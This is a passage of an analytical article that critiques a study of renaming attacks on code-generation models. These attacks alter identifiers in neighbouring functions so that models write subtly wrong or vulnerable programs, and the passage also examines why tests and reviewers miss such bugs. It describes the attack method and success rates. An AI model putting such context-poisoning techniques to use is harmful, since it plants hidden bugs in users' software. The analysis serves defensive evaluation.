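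Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, designed the score to compare a generated program with a reference solution. It is a weighted sum of four parts, and in their examples each part has the same weight:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = 0.25\,\text{BLEU} + 0.25\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + 0.25\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + 0.25\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share. The weighted version counts a language's keywords, such as `return`, more heavily. $\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}$ compares the two programs' syntax trees after removing the leaves, which hold the names. $\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$ compares the data flow, meaning which variable gets its value from which, after renaming the variables `var_0`, `var_1` and so on.

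The last two parts therefore ignore variable names by design. If two programs differ only in their variable names, both parts score 100, so CodeBLEU can't fall below 50. In Ren and colleagues' example, the only difference is that a local variable is called `c` in one program and `d` in the other. The four parts score 75.71, 76.46, 100 and 100, which average to 88.04. The researchers consider this an advantage over plain BLEU, because the program is just as correct with either name and a human expert would give it 100.

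That makes sense for grading programs, but not for judging a renaming. The two parts that use names only check whether tokens match, so replacing `c` with `d`, `count` or `howPlotAsk` would give the same 88.04, as long as the new name doesn't appear elsewhere in the code.

Even for its original purpose, CodeBLEU is only a rough guide. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev et al., 2022) compared six automatic scores, including CodeBLEU, with software developers' grades of generated Python. Every score disagreed with the developers' grades in more than 5% of cases. The paper also found that differences of less than two points between models were often not statistically significant, and most of the gaps in the table above are smaller than that.

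Human ratings would be better evidence than CodeBLEU scores of whether altered prompts still look natural, and Wang and colleagues consider human evaluation more reliable in general. They asked five annotators to rate prompts from 0 (not natural) to 1 (natural). The average was 0.92 for original prompts, 0.75 for altered HumanEval prompts and 0.80 for altered MBPP prompts. The structure and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU stayed between 0.92 and 1.00. However, the CodeBLEU scores cover only changes to code, while the annotators also saw docstrings with typos, which caused most of the drop in ratings.

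A careful reviewer would probably object to at least some of the renamings that Štorek and colleagues print. One attack on GPT 4.1 renamed `get_welcome_message`, a function that greets a user by name, to `configuredtargets`. The attack that removed the dot from the check on web addresses renamed the parameter `results` to `adapter_mode`, but the function's docstring still described `results`. This change preserves the code's semantics but makes its documentation wrong, and a reviewer could ask for a correction without knowing anything about adversarial attacks.

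## How often do the attacks succeed, and how many leave most tests passing?

Štorek and colleagues made eight models fail an average of about 84% of the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tasks that the models had solved without an attack. On roughly half the HumanEval+ tasks and just under a quarter of the MBPP+ tasks, at least one model wrote a wrong program that passed more than 90% of the tests. The last two figures combine results from all eight models, so the rate for any single model is lower.

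### The experiment

The researchers attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, GPT 4.1 and six open models. Every prompt had the same form as in the `derivative` example. It included three solved problems, drawn at random for each task, and told the model to imitate and reuse them and to pay attention to any global variables. The researchers also wrote the beginning of the model's reply, up to the point where the code starts, in which the model promised to follow these instructions.

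Štorek and colleagues consider this a cautious test because real assistants gather more code, and more relevant code, which should give an attacker more to work with. But the prompt tells the model to imitate and reuse functions that are mostly unrelated to its task, which probably increases their influence. These extra functions seem to have hurt the models' performance even before the attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 solved 70.73% of HumanEval+, less than the 76.2% that the much older GPT-4 scored in 2023 without any neighbouring functions.

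All the main runs used temperature 0. The researchers ran each search five times on the open models, each time with a different random seed (the number that determines which renamings the search draws). Repeating the full runs on the commercial models was too expensive, so the researchers did one full run on each, plus five small runs on 15 tasks per benchmark.

### Success rates

The table gives each model's pass@1 before the attack, the attack success rate (ASR) and the average number of queries per attack. The figures are for guided search, except for Claude, where only unguided search was possible.

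| Model | HumanEval+ pass@1 | ASR | Queries | MBPP+ pass@1 | ASR | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 70.73% | 92.00% | 145 | 67.29% | 98.42% | 75 |
| GPT 4.1 | 80.49% | 81.82% | 150 | 77.13% | 40.69% | 233 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.61% | 97.11% | 65 | 43.62% | 99.88% | 22 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 67.07% | 90.73% | 154 | 46.81% | 99.89% | 20 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 70.73% | 85.69% | 240 | 65.16% | 96.41% | 80 |
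| Codestral 22B | 75.00% | 78.70% | 263 | 57.71% | 99.36% | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 79.88% | 76.03% | 299 | 73.94% | 84.53% | 169 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 87.20% | 50.63% | 492 | 75.53% | 75.37% | 235 |

The paper reports three averages: 83.67% for bugs on these two benchmarks, 52.26% for vulnerabilities on CWEval, and 73.20%, the figure in its abstract, for all three benchmarks together. The last average therefore mixes programs that fail a test with programs that pass every functional test. Recalculating the averages shows that they count the six open models twice, once for each version of the search, and the commercial models once. Counting each model once, with its figures from the table, changes the average for bugs only slightly, to 84.2%.

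The open models that solved more tasks were also harder to attack. On HumanEval+, their order by pass@1 is exactly the reverse of their order by ASR. After the attack, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B still solved about 43% of the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 1.5%. A weak model presumably solves many tasks only narrowly, so it takes less to make it fail. Claude had a higher ASR than this pattern would predict, and so did GPT 4.1 on HumanEval+.

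GPT 4.1's low ASR on MBPP+ is odd, because every other model was easier to attack there than on HumanEval+. The gap also appeared in the five small runs, which gave an ASR of 76.40% on HumanEval+ and 45.27% on MBPP+. Štorek and colleagues could not find the cause, because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's internals.

The length of the search may be part of the explanation. In an earlier version of the paper, Štorek and colleagues attacked GPT-4o instead and got the opposite pattern, 33.81% on HumanEval+ and 66.43% on MBPP+. They wrote that cost had forced them to limit that search considerably. The search against GPT 4.1 on MBPP+ may have been limited too. A failed search normally runs until it reaches its limit, so if the average of 233 queries includes the 59% of searches that failed, the limit can't have been much above 390. The searches against Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on HumanEval+ averaged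 492 queries, so at least some of them ran longer. The limit may have depended on the benchmark rather than the model, but a longer search might well have succeeded on more of GPT 4.1's tasks.

### Programs that still pass most tests

After the attacks, the researchers went through the test results to see how badly the programs had failed. They counted the problems on which at least one of the eight models wrote a partly wrong program:

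| Wrong program passes | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| At least one test | 95.51% | 68.82% |
| More than 90% of tests | 48.72% | 22.64% |

It is unclear which problems these percentages cover. The HumanEval+ figures match 149 and 76 problems out of 156, and no whole number out of the full 164 gives either figure. The missing eight may be problems that no model had solved, or that no attack could break. As shares of the whole benchmark, the figures would be about 91% and 46%. The MBPP+ figures don't correspond to whole numbers out of 378 tasks, or out of the 376 that the models' starting scores imply. Claude's ASR of exactly 92.00% on HumanEval+ requires a number of tasks divisible by 25, but its starting score implies 116. These discrepancies don't change the overall findings much, but they make the decimals hard to trust.

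The pooling matters more. A problem enters the count if any one of eight models wrote a suitable program, and probably if it did so in any of several runs. Suppose each model wrote a program that passed over 90% of the tests on only 8% of the problems, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the eight did so on a given problem would be

$$1-(1-0.08)^8 \approx 0.49,$$

which is almost exactly the reported 48.72%. Real models tend to stumble on the same problems, so the typical rate for one model is probably higher than 8%, but it could be far below 48.72%.

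The earlier version of the paper, which covers a partly different set of six models, gives rates for some individual models. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B wrote partly wrong programs on 53.66% of HumanEval+ problems, while the pooled figure was 90.26%. It wrote programs that passed over 90% of the tests but failed others on 18.29% of problems, and CodeQwen 1.5 did so on 14.02%. Štorek and colleagues describe these two models as especially vulnerable, so the rates for the other four were presumably lower.

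For DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, 53.66% is 88 problems, or 80% of the 110 it solved before the attack. So renaming usually didn't make the code collapse, at least for this model.

On 22 tasks, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B wrote programs that failed only one test. That would be 15% of the 143 tasks it had solved on HumanEval+, or 8% of the 284 it had solved on MBPP+. Claude's `derivative` function from the first section also failed only one test.

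When a program fails one test out of hundreds, the failure is hard to notice, but a questionable test could also have caused it. If the reference solution makes an arbitrary choice on some corner case, as in the derivative task, a sensible program may differ from it only there. Someone would have to read the 22 programs to find out how many contain a mistake that a user would care about.

Partly wrong programs were less common on MBPP+, although the attacks succeeded more often there. On nearly a third of its problems, no model wrote a wrong program that passed even one test. One reason may be that MBPP's functions are so short that a mistake affects almost every input. Models may also have sometimes given their functions the wrong name. The prompt includes an instruction to follow the naming conventions of the neighbouring functions, and the search fills those functions with names from other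 projects, some of them in a different style. If a model copied that style in its own function's name, every test would fail because it couldn't call the function, even if the logic was right.

The attacker doesn't control which inputs the program gets wrong. In the earlier version, Štorek and colleagues say that choosing which tests fail was beyond the scope of their study. Renaming can cause a subtle bug, but these experiments don't show that an attacker could use it to plant a specific bug.

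### How much is the choice of name responsible for?

If the attack depended on finding special names, guided search should do much better than unguided search, which tries names at random. Guidance raised the attack success rate against the open models by an average of 5.2 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 1.2 on MBPP+. The largest gain was 8.79 points, for DeepSeek Coder 33B on HumanEval+.

Even these gains may not come from the confidence scores, because guided search can also change several names at once and unguided search cannot. Testing a version that combines random renamings without using confidence scores would show which difference matters.

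Most of the success therefore comes from trying random names until one of them works. Dividing queries by the success rate, as in the earlier estimate for Claude, gives these rough numbers of renamings per success for unguided search:

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 158 | 76 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 187 | 25 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 368 | 88 |
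| Codestral 22B | 368 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 447 | 221 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 1,152 | 312 |

The great majority of the renamings the search tried did no harm. Across the five runs, the results had a standard deviation of less than two percentage points on both benchmarks. Each run drew its own random names, so it seems that many different names can break the same kind of task.

Such rare failures could have two less interesting explanations. The model might sometimes write a different program when given exactly the same prompt again, in which case the renaming didn't cause the failure. Or any small edit might occasionally cause such a failure, even one that changes no names.

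### Identical prompts, different programs

In theory, greedy decoding gives the same program every time for the same prompt. In practice it often doesn't. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits of a sum. Python shows the effect with three numbers:

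```python
>>> (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3
0.6000000000000001
>>> 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)
0.6
```

A provider processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses the order of additions according to the batch's shape. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on what else is in the batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one is chosen. A new name in the prompt can have the same effect, so the two causes are hard to tell apart from the output alone.

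Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent GPT-3.5 each programming problem five times and compared the resulting programs' outputs on the benchmark's tests. Even at temperature 0, 18.29% of HumanEval problems had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. The figure was 27.40% for APPS and 43.64% for CodeContests, two sets of harder problems.

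They also asked for five programs in a single request. On CodeContests at temperature 0, those five were identical, while programs from separate requests differed considerably. That fits the idea that the variation comes from how the provider handles each request.

Later studies disagree about how much this matters. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same test at temperature 0. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than any in the XOXO study. At temperature 0, the model wrote between 6 and 11 different programs per experiment, but all of them were correct and differed only in things like variable names, comments and the arrangement of the code.

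The difficulty of the task probably explains some of the disagreement. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares greedy decoding across batch sizes and across types and numbers of graphics processors. With a common 16-bit number format, accuracy varied modestly on the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and much more on the medium and hard ones. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are closer in difficulty to the easy problems.

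Claude received an average of 145 queries on HumanEval+. If it made a chance error on 0.5% of identical requests (a hypothetical rate), 145 queries would produce at least one failure about 52% of the time.

This is a serious possibility for Claude and GPT 4.1, which Štorek and colleagues reached through commercial services, but a much weaker explanation for the open models. The researchers ran those themselves, with one graphics processor per attack, so other people's requests could not end up in the same batch. Attacks on the open models still had success rates between 51% and 97% on HumanEval+. Unless the output of the researchers' own software varied a great deal between requests, the renamings must have caused most of those failures.

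### Would any other edit do the same?

It is harder to rule out the possibility that the names themselves don't matter. The random changes in ReCode that made models fail included typos and blank lines as well as new names. A model this fragile would presumably also react to a search that used only blank lines, although there are far fewer ways to add blank lines to three short functions than to rename things in them.

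*NameTrap* (2026) tested attacks on the coding agent Aider and found a success rate of 56.0% with names chosen to mislead and 20.0% with random names. This is only a partial comparison because the paper measures vulnerabilities, not functional bugs.

A proper control for the XOXO results would include both checks mentioned earlier, repeating the unchanged prompt as often as the attack queries the model and rerunning each successful attack. It would also include the same number of queries with harmless edits that don't change the names, such as reordering the three neighbouring functions.

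An attack is real only if the altered prompts fail clearly more often than the unchanged ones. Otherwise, a renaming that seemed to work would have no effect on the victim. If reordering the functions worked as well as renaming, the attack would still be real, because an attacker doesn't care why an edit works, but it would be less portable. An error that depends on a near tie between two tokens may disappear if the victim's file differs from the attacker's copy by a single line, while a name that misleads the model through its meaning should keep working.

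The GitHub Copilot demonstration comes closest to such a control, because the unsafe query appeared repeatedly with the new name and never with the old one. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, but this is only one case, and the new name's meaning is obviously related to the flaw.

### Results at temperature 1

Štorek and colleagues also attacked Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the open model that had resisted best, at temperature 1:

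| Benchmark | ASR at 0 | ASR at 1 | Queries at 0 | Queries at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 50.63% | 99.56% | 492 | 70 |
| MBPP+ | 75.37% | 97.50% | 235 | 63 |
| CWEval | 27.69% | 82.54% | 5,839 | 1,456 |

They conclude that higher temperatures make models easier to attack and that their results at temperature 0 are a lower bound for real products. The first conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers, because some of the failures may be chance errors that random sampling produces without any attack. On HumanEval+, the search found about one failure in every 70 attempts. If the model got these tasks wrong 1.4% of the time with the original prompt, repeating that prompt would have produced a similar result.

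An error rate of 1.4% would be quite low for random sampling. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 received five identical requests for each HumanEval problem, and on 39.63% of the problems it produced at least one program that passed every test and another that passed none. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B is a better model and surely more consistent, but it would have to be extremely consistent for the renamings to have caused many of the errors.

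The experiment also says little about real assistants, since the ones whose settings the researchers could see used temperatures of 0.2 or less.

### Vulnerable programs that pass every functional test

The successful attacks on CWEval are the extreme case of a fault that ordinary tests miss, because the programs pass every functional test. The task counts below again assume that the benchmark has 25 tasks:

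| Model | Tasks solved before | ASR | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 10 | 40.00% | 4,690 |
| GPT 4.1 | 12 | 50.00% | 4,144 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 54.00% | 3,719 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 9 | 66.67% | 2,984 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 12 | 63.97% | 3,239 |
| Codestral 22B | 12 | 62.58% | 2,927 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 12 | 55.00% | 3,813 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 13 | 27.69% | 5,839 |

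Claude's 40% is four tasks out of ten. With so few tasks, most of the differences between models mean little. DeepSeek Coder 33B even did slightly worse under unguided search than under guided search, which Štorek and colleagues attribute to the small benchmark. The attacks produced 17 types of vulnerability, but that count again combines all eight models.

Chance errors are a bigger worry here than on the other benchmarks because the searches were so long. Suppose Claude wrote a working but vulnerable program in response to one in 10,000 identical requests. That would be nearly impossible to notice in normal use, but 4,690 requests would produce at least one such program about 37% of the time, which is close to the reported 40%. So Claude's result on CWEval is weak evidence that renaming caused the vulnerabilities. The results for the open models are more convincing, for the same reason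 as before.

### Would newer models do better?

The two commercial models date from October 2024 and April 2025, and the open ones are of a similar age or older. All eight are far behind the models programmers use at the end of 2026, so the success rates describe how those older models behaved and are not an estimate of today's risk.

The pattern among the open models suggests that the rates would be lower for the best current models, which solve about 95% of HumanEval+. A model that solves a task easily should have fewer near ties at the points that affect correctness. The Claude Opus 4.6 result also supports this, since none of its variations between runs affected correctness. But GPT 4.1 solved about as many HumanEval+ tasks as Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B and was somewhat easier to break, so a high starting score doesn't guarantee that a model is harder to break.

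The failures that remain in stronger models could also be harder to spot. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B resisted the attack better than any other open model, but its programs failed only one test on 22 tasks. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, a much weaker model, did so on 15 tasks in the earlier version of the study. Two models are too few to show a trend, but it would make sense for a stronger model to get most of a function right even when the attack causes a mistake.

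## Why do tests, reviewers and models miss these bugs?

Tests catch a partly wrong program only if at least one of them uses an input that the program handles incorrectly. People who read the code have to notice one wrong symbol or a missing line. In a 2026 experiment, programmers found and fixed fewer than half of the faults that the visible checks had missed. Models were also poor reviewers in 2024. Current models catch nearly all planted bugs in short functions, but also raise some false alarms.

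### The chance that every test misses

Suppose a bug shows on a fraction $p$ of all inputs, and a tester picks $k$ inputs at random, independently of each other. By the same reasoning as for an attacker's repeated tries, the chance that they all miss it is

$$(1-p)^k.$$

The table gives this chance for three tests, as in MBPP, for ten, and for 764, the average in HumanEval+:

| Inputs that show the bug | 3 tests | 10 tests | 764 tests |
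|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 35% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 99% | 47% |

A handful of random tests will therefore usually miss a bug that affects one input in a hundred, while hundreds will almost always find it. But real tests aren't chosen at random, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of finding the bug.

People tend to test the inputs that come to mind first, which often resemble each other. If 764 tests contain only 40 really different kinds of input (an invented number), the chance of missing a 1% bug is closer to 67% than to 0.05%. Boundary cases, where a rule changes from one outcome to another, are also easy to leave out. For example, a shop might charge 5 for delivery and waive the fee for orders of 50 or more:

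```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total > 50:      # should be >=
        return 0
    return 5
```

This function is wrong for only one total. If a tester draws random totals between 0.01 and 100.00, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing the bug, and 764 such tests would miss it about 93% of the time. A tester who thinks of the boundary needs only one test, but a programmer who overlooked the case in the function will probably overlook it again in the tests. Customers may find the bug sooner, because round totals are more common in shops than among random numbers.

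Even large test suites leave such gaps. For *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) collected 424 supposedly correct Python and Java programs that had passed the strongest public tests for their tasks, including HumanEval+ where it applied. Later checks found that 79 of them fail on inputs the task descriptions allow. Of these, 29 fail only at numeric limits, such as when an integer is too large for its data type. Many programmers would forgive that, but the remaining 50 have other faults. There may be more faulty programs among the 424, because the search concentrated on those a model had rejected.

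Sometimes bugs go unnoticed because the tests never run their checks. Farrag took his programs from an earlier study's public data, in which the tests for the MBPP tasks defined their checks but never called them. All 533 reference solutions passed, and so did 252 deliberately faulty programs. Once Farrag called the checks, none of the faulty programs passed.

### Tests that a model writes from faulty code

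Many programmers now also ask a model to write the tests. If the model reads the faulty program first, it may mistake the fault for intended behaviour. For example, a model that reads the `derivative` function with the extra check could write `assert derivative([5]) == [0]`. The faulty function passes this test, but a version corrected to match the reference solution would fail it.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens. They used 318 faulty methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects that includes the repaired version of each program. Eleven models wrote tests for the methods, and the researchers ran each test on both versions. A test endorses the bug if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the repaired one. A test exposes the bug if it does the opposite.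 These are the average shares of all the tests the models wrote:

| Code in the prompt | Tests that endorse the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty version | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Repaired version | 0.46% | 8.51% |

With the faulty code in the prompt, models were more likely to write a test that expects the buggy behavior than one that exposes the bug. Both kinds of test were rare because most tests never triggered the bug. About 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty version also passed on the repaired one. On average, a model wrote at least one test that exposed the bug for only 45 of the 318 methods.

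One method was supposed to check whether two pieces of text are the same, even if Java stores them as different types of object. The faulty version returned `false` for two copies of "abc" stored as different types. A model that read this code wrote a test that passes only if the method returns `false`.

Faulty code in the prompt can lead a model to write tests that endorse the bug, because the model has to supply each test's expected answer and the code gives it one. Zhao and colleagues also found this effect in the models' token probabilities. They had DeepSeek-V3 score tests written by other companies' models, using the average log-probability per token, which Štorek and colleagues call confidence. Tests that endorse a bug scored −1.21 with the faulty code in the prompt and −1.31 with the repaired code. Because this difference of 0.1 is a per-token average, it makes a 50-token test about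 150 times more probable. Tests that expose a bug scored lower with the faulty code (−1.30) than with the repaired code (−1.23).

Hiding the method body lowered the share of tests that assert the buggy behavior to 1.62%, which also suggests that the faulty code was the cause. Adding a description of the method that the model had written from the faulty code made almost no difference when the code stayed in the prompt.

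More capable models were not safer. Models that reason step by step before answering wrote tests that required the faulty result 4.61% of the time, compared with 2.94% for the others, and their tests exposed the bug less often. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models that understand code better are more easily misled by it. This is plausible, because a model that can work out exactly what a faulty program returns can also write a test that requires it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the bugs came from ordinary software projects, so the rates may differ for current models and for bugs caused by an attack.

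### Can a model tell that a program is wrong?

A model can also review the code directly. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, tested this on wrong programs that look plausible, which they call counterfeits. They had three open models write many solutions to each task, then discarded the wrong ones that failed too badly. On HumanEval, they discarded those that passed fewer than 10% of EvalPlus's tests. Each task had five correct programs and five counterfeits, so a reviewer that guessed would be right half the time.

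CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, and GPT-4 about 80%. The three weaker models mostly erred by approving counterfeits. For example, one task is to check whether every opening bracket in a string has a matching closing bracket. GPT-3.5 approved a program that worked roughly like this:

```python
def balanced(s):
    return s.count("<") == s.count(">")
```

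The function gives the right answer for `<>` and `<<>`, but it also accepts `><`, where the closing bracket comes first. GPT-3.5 missed this mistake, even though it accounted for the order when asked to write the function itself. In general, models were no better at judging programs for tasks they usually solved than for tasks they usually failed. Their own counterfeits were also about as hard for them to judge as those of other models, so a second model of similar ability would not have helped much.

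In another experiment, models had to predict a program's output without seeing the task description. On inputs where a counterfeit was wrong, the models other than GPT-4 often predicted the output of a correct program. They seem to have recognised what the code was for and assumed that it worked.

Models also did poorly at repairing their own programs. Gu and colleagues told a model that its program was wrong, without saying which test had failed, and asked for a correction. They compared the success rate with that of generating a new program from the original description. On 35 of 81 HumanEval tasks, DeepSeek-Coder 33B succeeded more often by repairing its program. In the study's other settings, generating a new program worked better for a large majority of tasks.

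### Small edits in familiar functions

Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, made deliberate use of this tendency to fill in what a familiar program should do. They took well-known functions and changed a detail, as in this check for vowels:

```python
def is_vowel(c):
    return c in "aeioAEIOU"
```

The lower-case `u` is missing, so the function is wrong for one letter. Models often said that it would return `True` for `u`.

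To measure the effect, the researchers inserted ten such functions into 50 short programs, so that each program's output depended on the function's result. They asked three models to predict the output, ten times for each combination. As a control, they also inserted the familiar functions without the edit. The table gives the share of correct predictions:

| Model | Original program | With the normal function | With the edited function |
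|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 93.5% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 77.2% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2% | 88.2% | 24.1% |

The models could follow the longer programs well, so the edit must have caused accuracy to collapse. Average accuracy was still only 16.7% when the models were given a detailed warning about such edits, with an example. Replacing all the names in the functions with random strings helped only a little, so the models were recognising the structure of the code more than its names. This distinguishes the effect from renaming attacks.

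These figures exaggerate how often models overlook small edits in general, because the researchers kept only edits that fooled GPT-4o. Most of their 1,000 search attempts produced nothing usable. The results do show that someone looking for a blind spot can find one with few resources, and that other companies' models often have the same one.

The researchers also tried a few edits on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before answering. These models caught most of them, but not all. A common function for computing powers contains the line `if mod: base %= mod`, which replaces `base` with its remainder after division by `mod`, provided that there is a `mod`. The edited version puts everything in one expression:

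```python
base %= mod if mod else base
```

Without a `mod`, the new line divides `base` by itself and leaves a remainder of zero. The three models' average accuracy fell from 100% to 13% on programs that depended on this function.

### Model reviewers in 2026

Newer models are much better at rejecting faulty code, but older ones also had the opposite problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct programs, especially when the prompt asked them to explain the fault and propose a fix. In November 2026, Farrag repeated that experiment with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model read a written requirement and a short program, and judged whether the program met it. Farrag also corrected the labels, since some of the "correct" programs were faulty and some of the "buggy" ones were fine. These are the results when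 the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix:

| | Older models | Newer models, same scoring | Newer models, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs accepted | 7.9% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Correct programs rejected | 60.7% | 20.3% | 5.9% |

With the same scoring, most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Incorrect labels explain much of the rest, because a reviewer can't score well against them. When prompted only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones.

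Repair has also improved. When the models rejected a buggy program, 85.1% of their fixes passed HumanEval+ or MBPP+, though the rate on MBPP+ alone was 68.0%. The models found faults that the tests had missed. Farrag checked the supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected and confirmed 39 new faults, 29 of which a model had already named in its review.

The remaining false alarms make up a larger share of warnings when bugs are rare. If 10 out of 100 programs are buggy, a reviewer with the corrected rates for the longer prompt would flag about 10 buggy programs and 5 correct ones. If only one in 100 is buggy, it would still flag nearly 6 correct programs, and about 85% of its warnings would be false. Acting on a false warning can also break a working program. Of the fixes that models proposed for programs with no known fault, 28.9% failed the tests or did not run.

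The 60% and 99% accuracies aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different kinds of buggy programs. Gu and colleagues used incorrect programs that models had written themselves and that passed some of the tests. Farrag used buggy programs from public benchmarks, mostly with planted bugs, and doesn't report how many tests each one fails. Some of those bugs may be easy to spot, and some of the models may have seen the correct versions in training. Testing current reviewers on programs from successful renaming attacks would show how well they catch those bugs.

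Short functions with a written requirement are also the easiest code to review. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), which used code from Tencent, reports that models often overlooked boundary conditions in code with many loops and deeply nested branches. The models failed to track each variable's value as the number of steps grew.

The code may also lack the information a reviewer needs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which the bug broke a professional convention. One function, for example, divided an insurance premium by 365 days regardless of the actual length of the year. The arithmetic looks right to someone who doesn't know the convention. Across four models, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. Each experiment had only five functions, so the range is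 more informative than an average.

Models can also miss a fault when the description states the requirement it violates. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), models approved some incorrect functions. In 37% of these misjudgements, the model failed to detect the bad behaviour, such as a missing null check that the description explicitly required. In another 32%, it did not recognise that the function had to use particular code from elsewhere in the project.

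### How often do people notice?

Štorek and colleagues say that the subtle bugs from their attack are hard for developers to detect during code review, but they did not show the programs to any reviewers. They cite *The Counterfeit Conundrum* for this claim, which tested models rather than people. In that study, Gu and colleagues even say that a person could easily recognise many of their counterfeits as wrong, because an incorrect program had to pass only 10% of the tests to count as one.

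The best measurement of what people miss comes from a laboratory study that involved no attack, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In it, 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the visible checks in two, and contained a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an edge case. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

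Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a programmer's confidence would have been almost useless as a warning. But participants readily noticed a problem when the checks failed.

Skill made a difference, though the groups were small:

| Python skill, by own account | Participants | Silent defects resolved |
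|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The task mattered even more than skill. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so a different choice of bugs could have produced a quite different average.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the fix, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reading finds more bugs. But those who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing, which would be consistent with reading and thinking.

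After three tasks, the participants saw how their solutions had done. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. A visible failure also seemed to make them more careful, but perhaps not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The size of this drop is very uncertain because the second group had so few tasks.

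The participants were 19 to 35 years old and most described themselves as intermediate programmers, so experienced professional reviewers might do better. But those reviewers might do worse on a large change to an unfamiliar project, because they would have far more code to read and less reason to suspect any particular line.

It isn't clear that labelling code as model-generated would help reviewers find these bugs. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but labels said that a model had generated some parts. Participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, up to 60% longer for complex code. The jumps between the points they looked at, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness, stayed about the same length.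 The files contained planted faults, but the researchers chose not to score whether anyone found them, so the study can't show whether the extra time helped participants find more faults.

Once a test has revealed a fault, a small bug is easier to fix than a program based on a misunderstood request. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course. Whenever a model wrote a correct solution, the system replaced it with a version containing one realistic bug and showed the students which test failed. Compared with cases where the model had misunderstood their request, students more often repaired these programs by editing the code directly, and their next attempt was more likely to succeed. But these students knew from the failed test that the program was wrong, and a programmer whose tests all pass gets no such signal.

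### Why static analysers seldom find these bugs

A static analyser examines code without running it, by comparing it with a set of rules or tracing how data moves through the program. Such tools are good at finding known types of mistake. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) recommends one of them, SonarQube, for flagging familiar bad patterns in generated code before the code enters a project.

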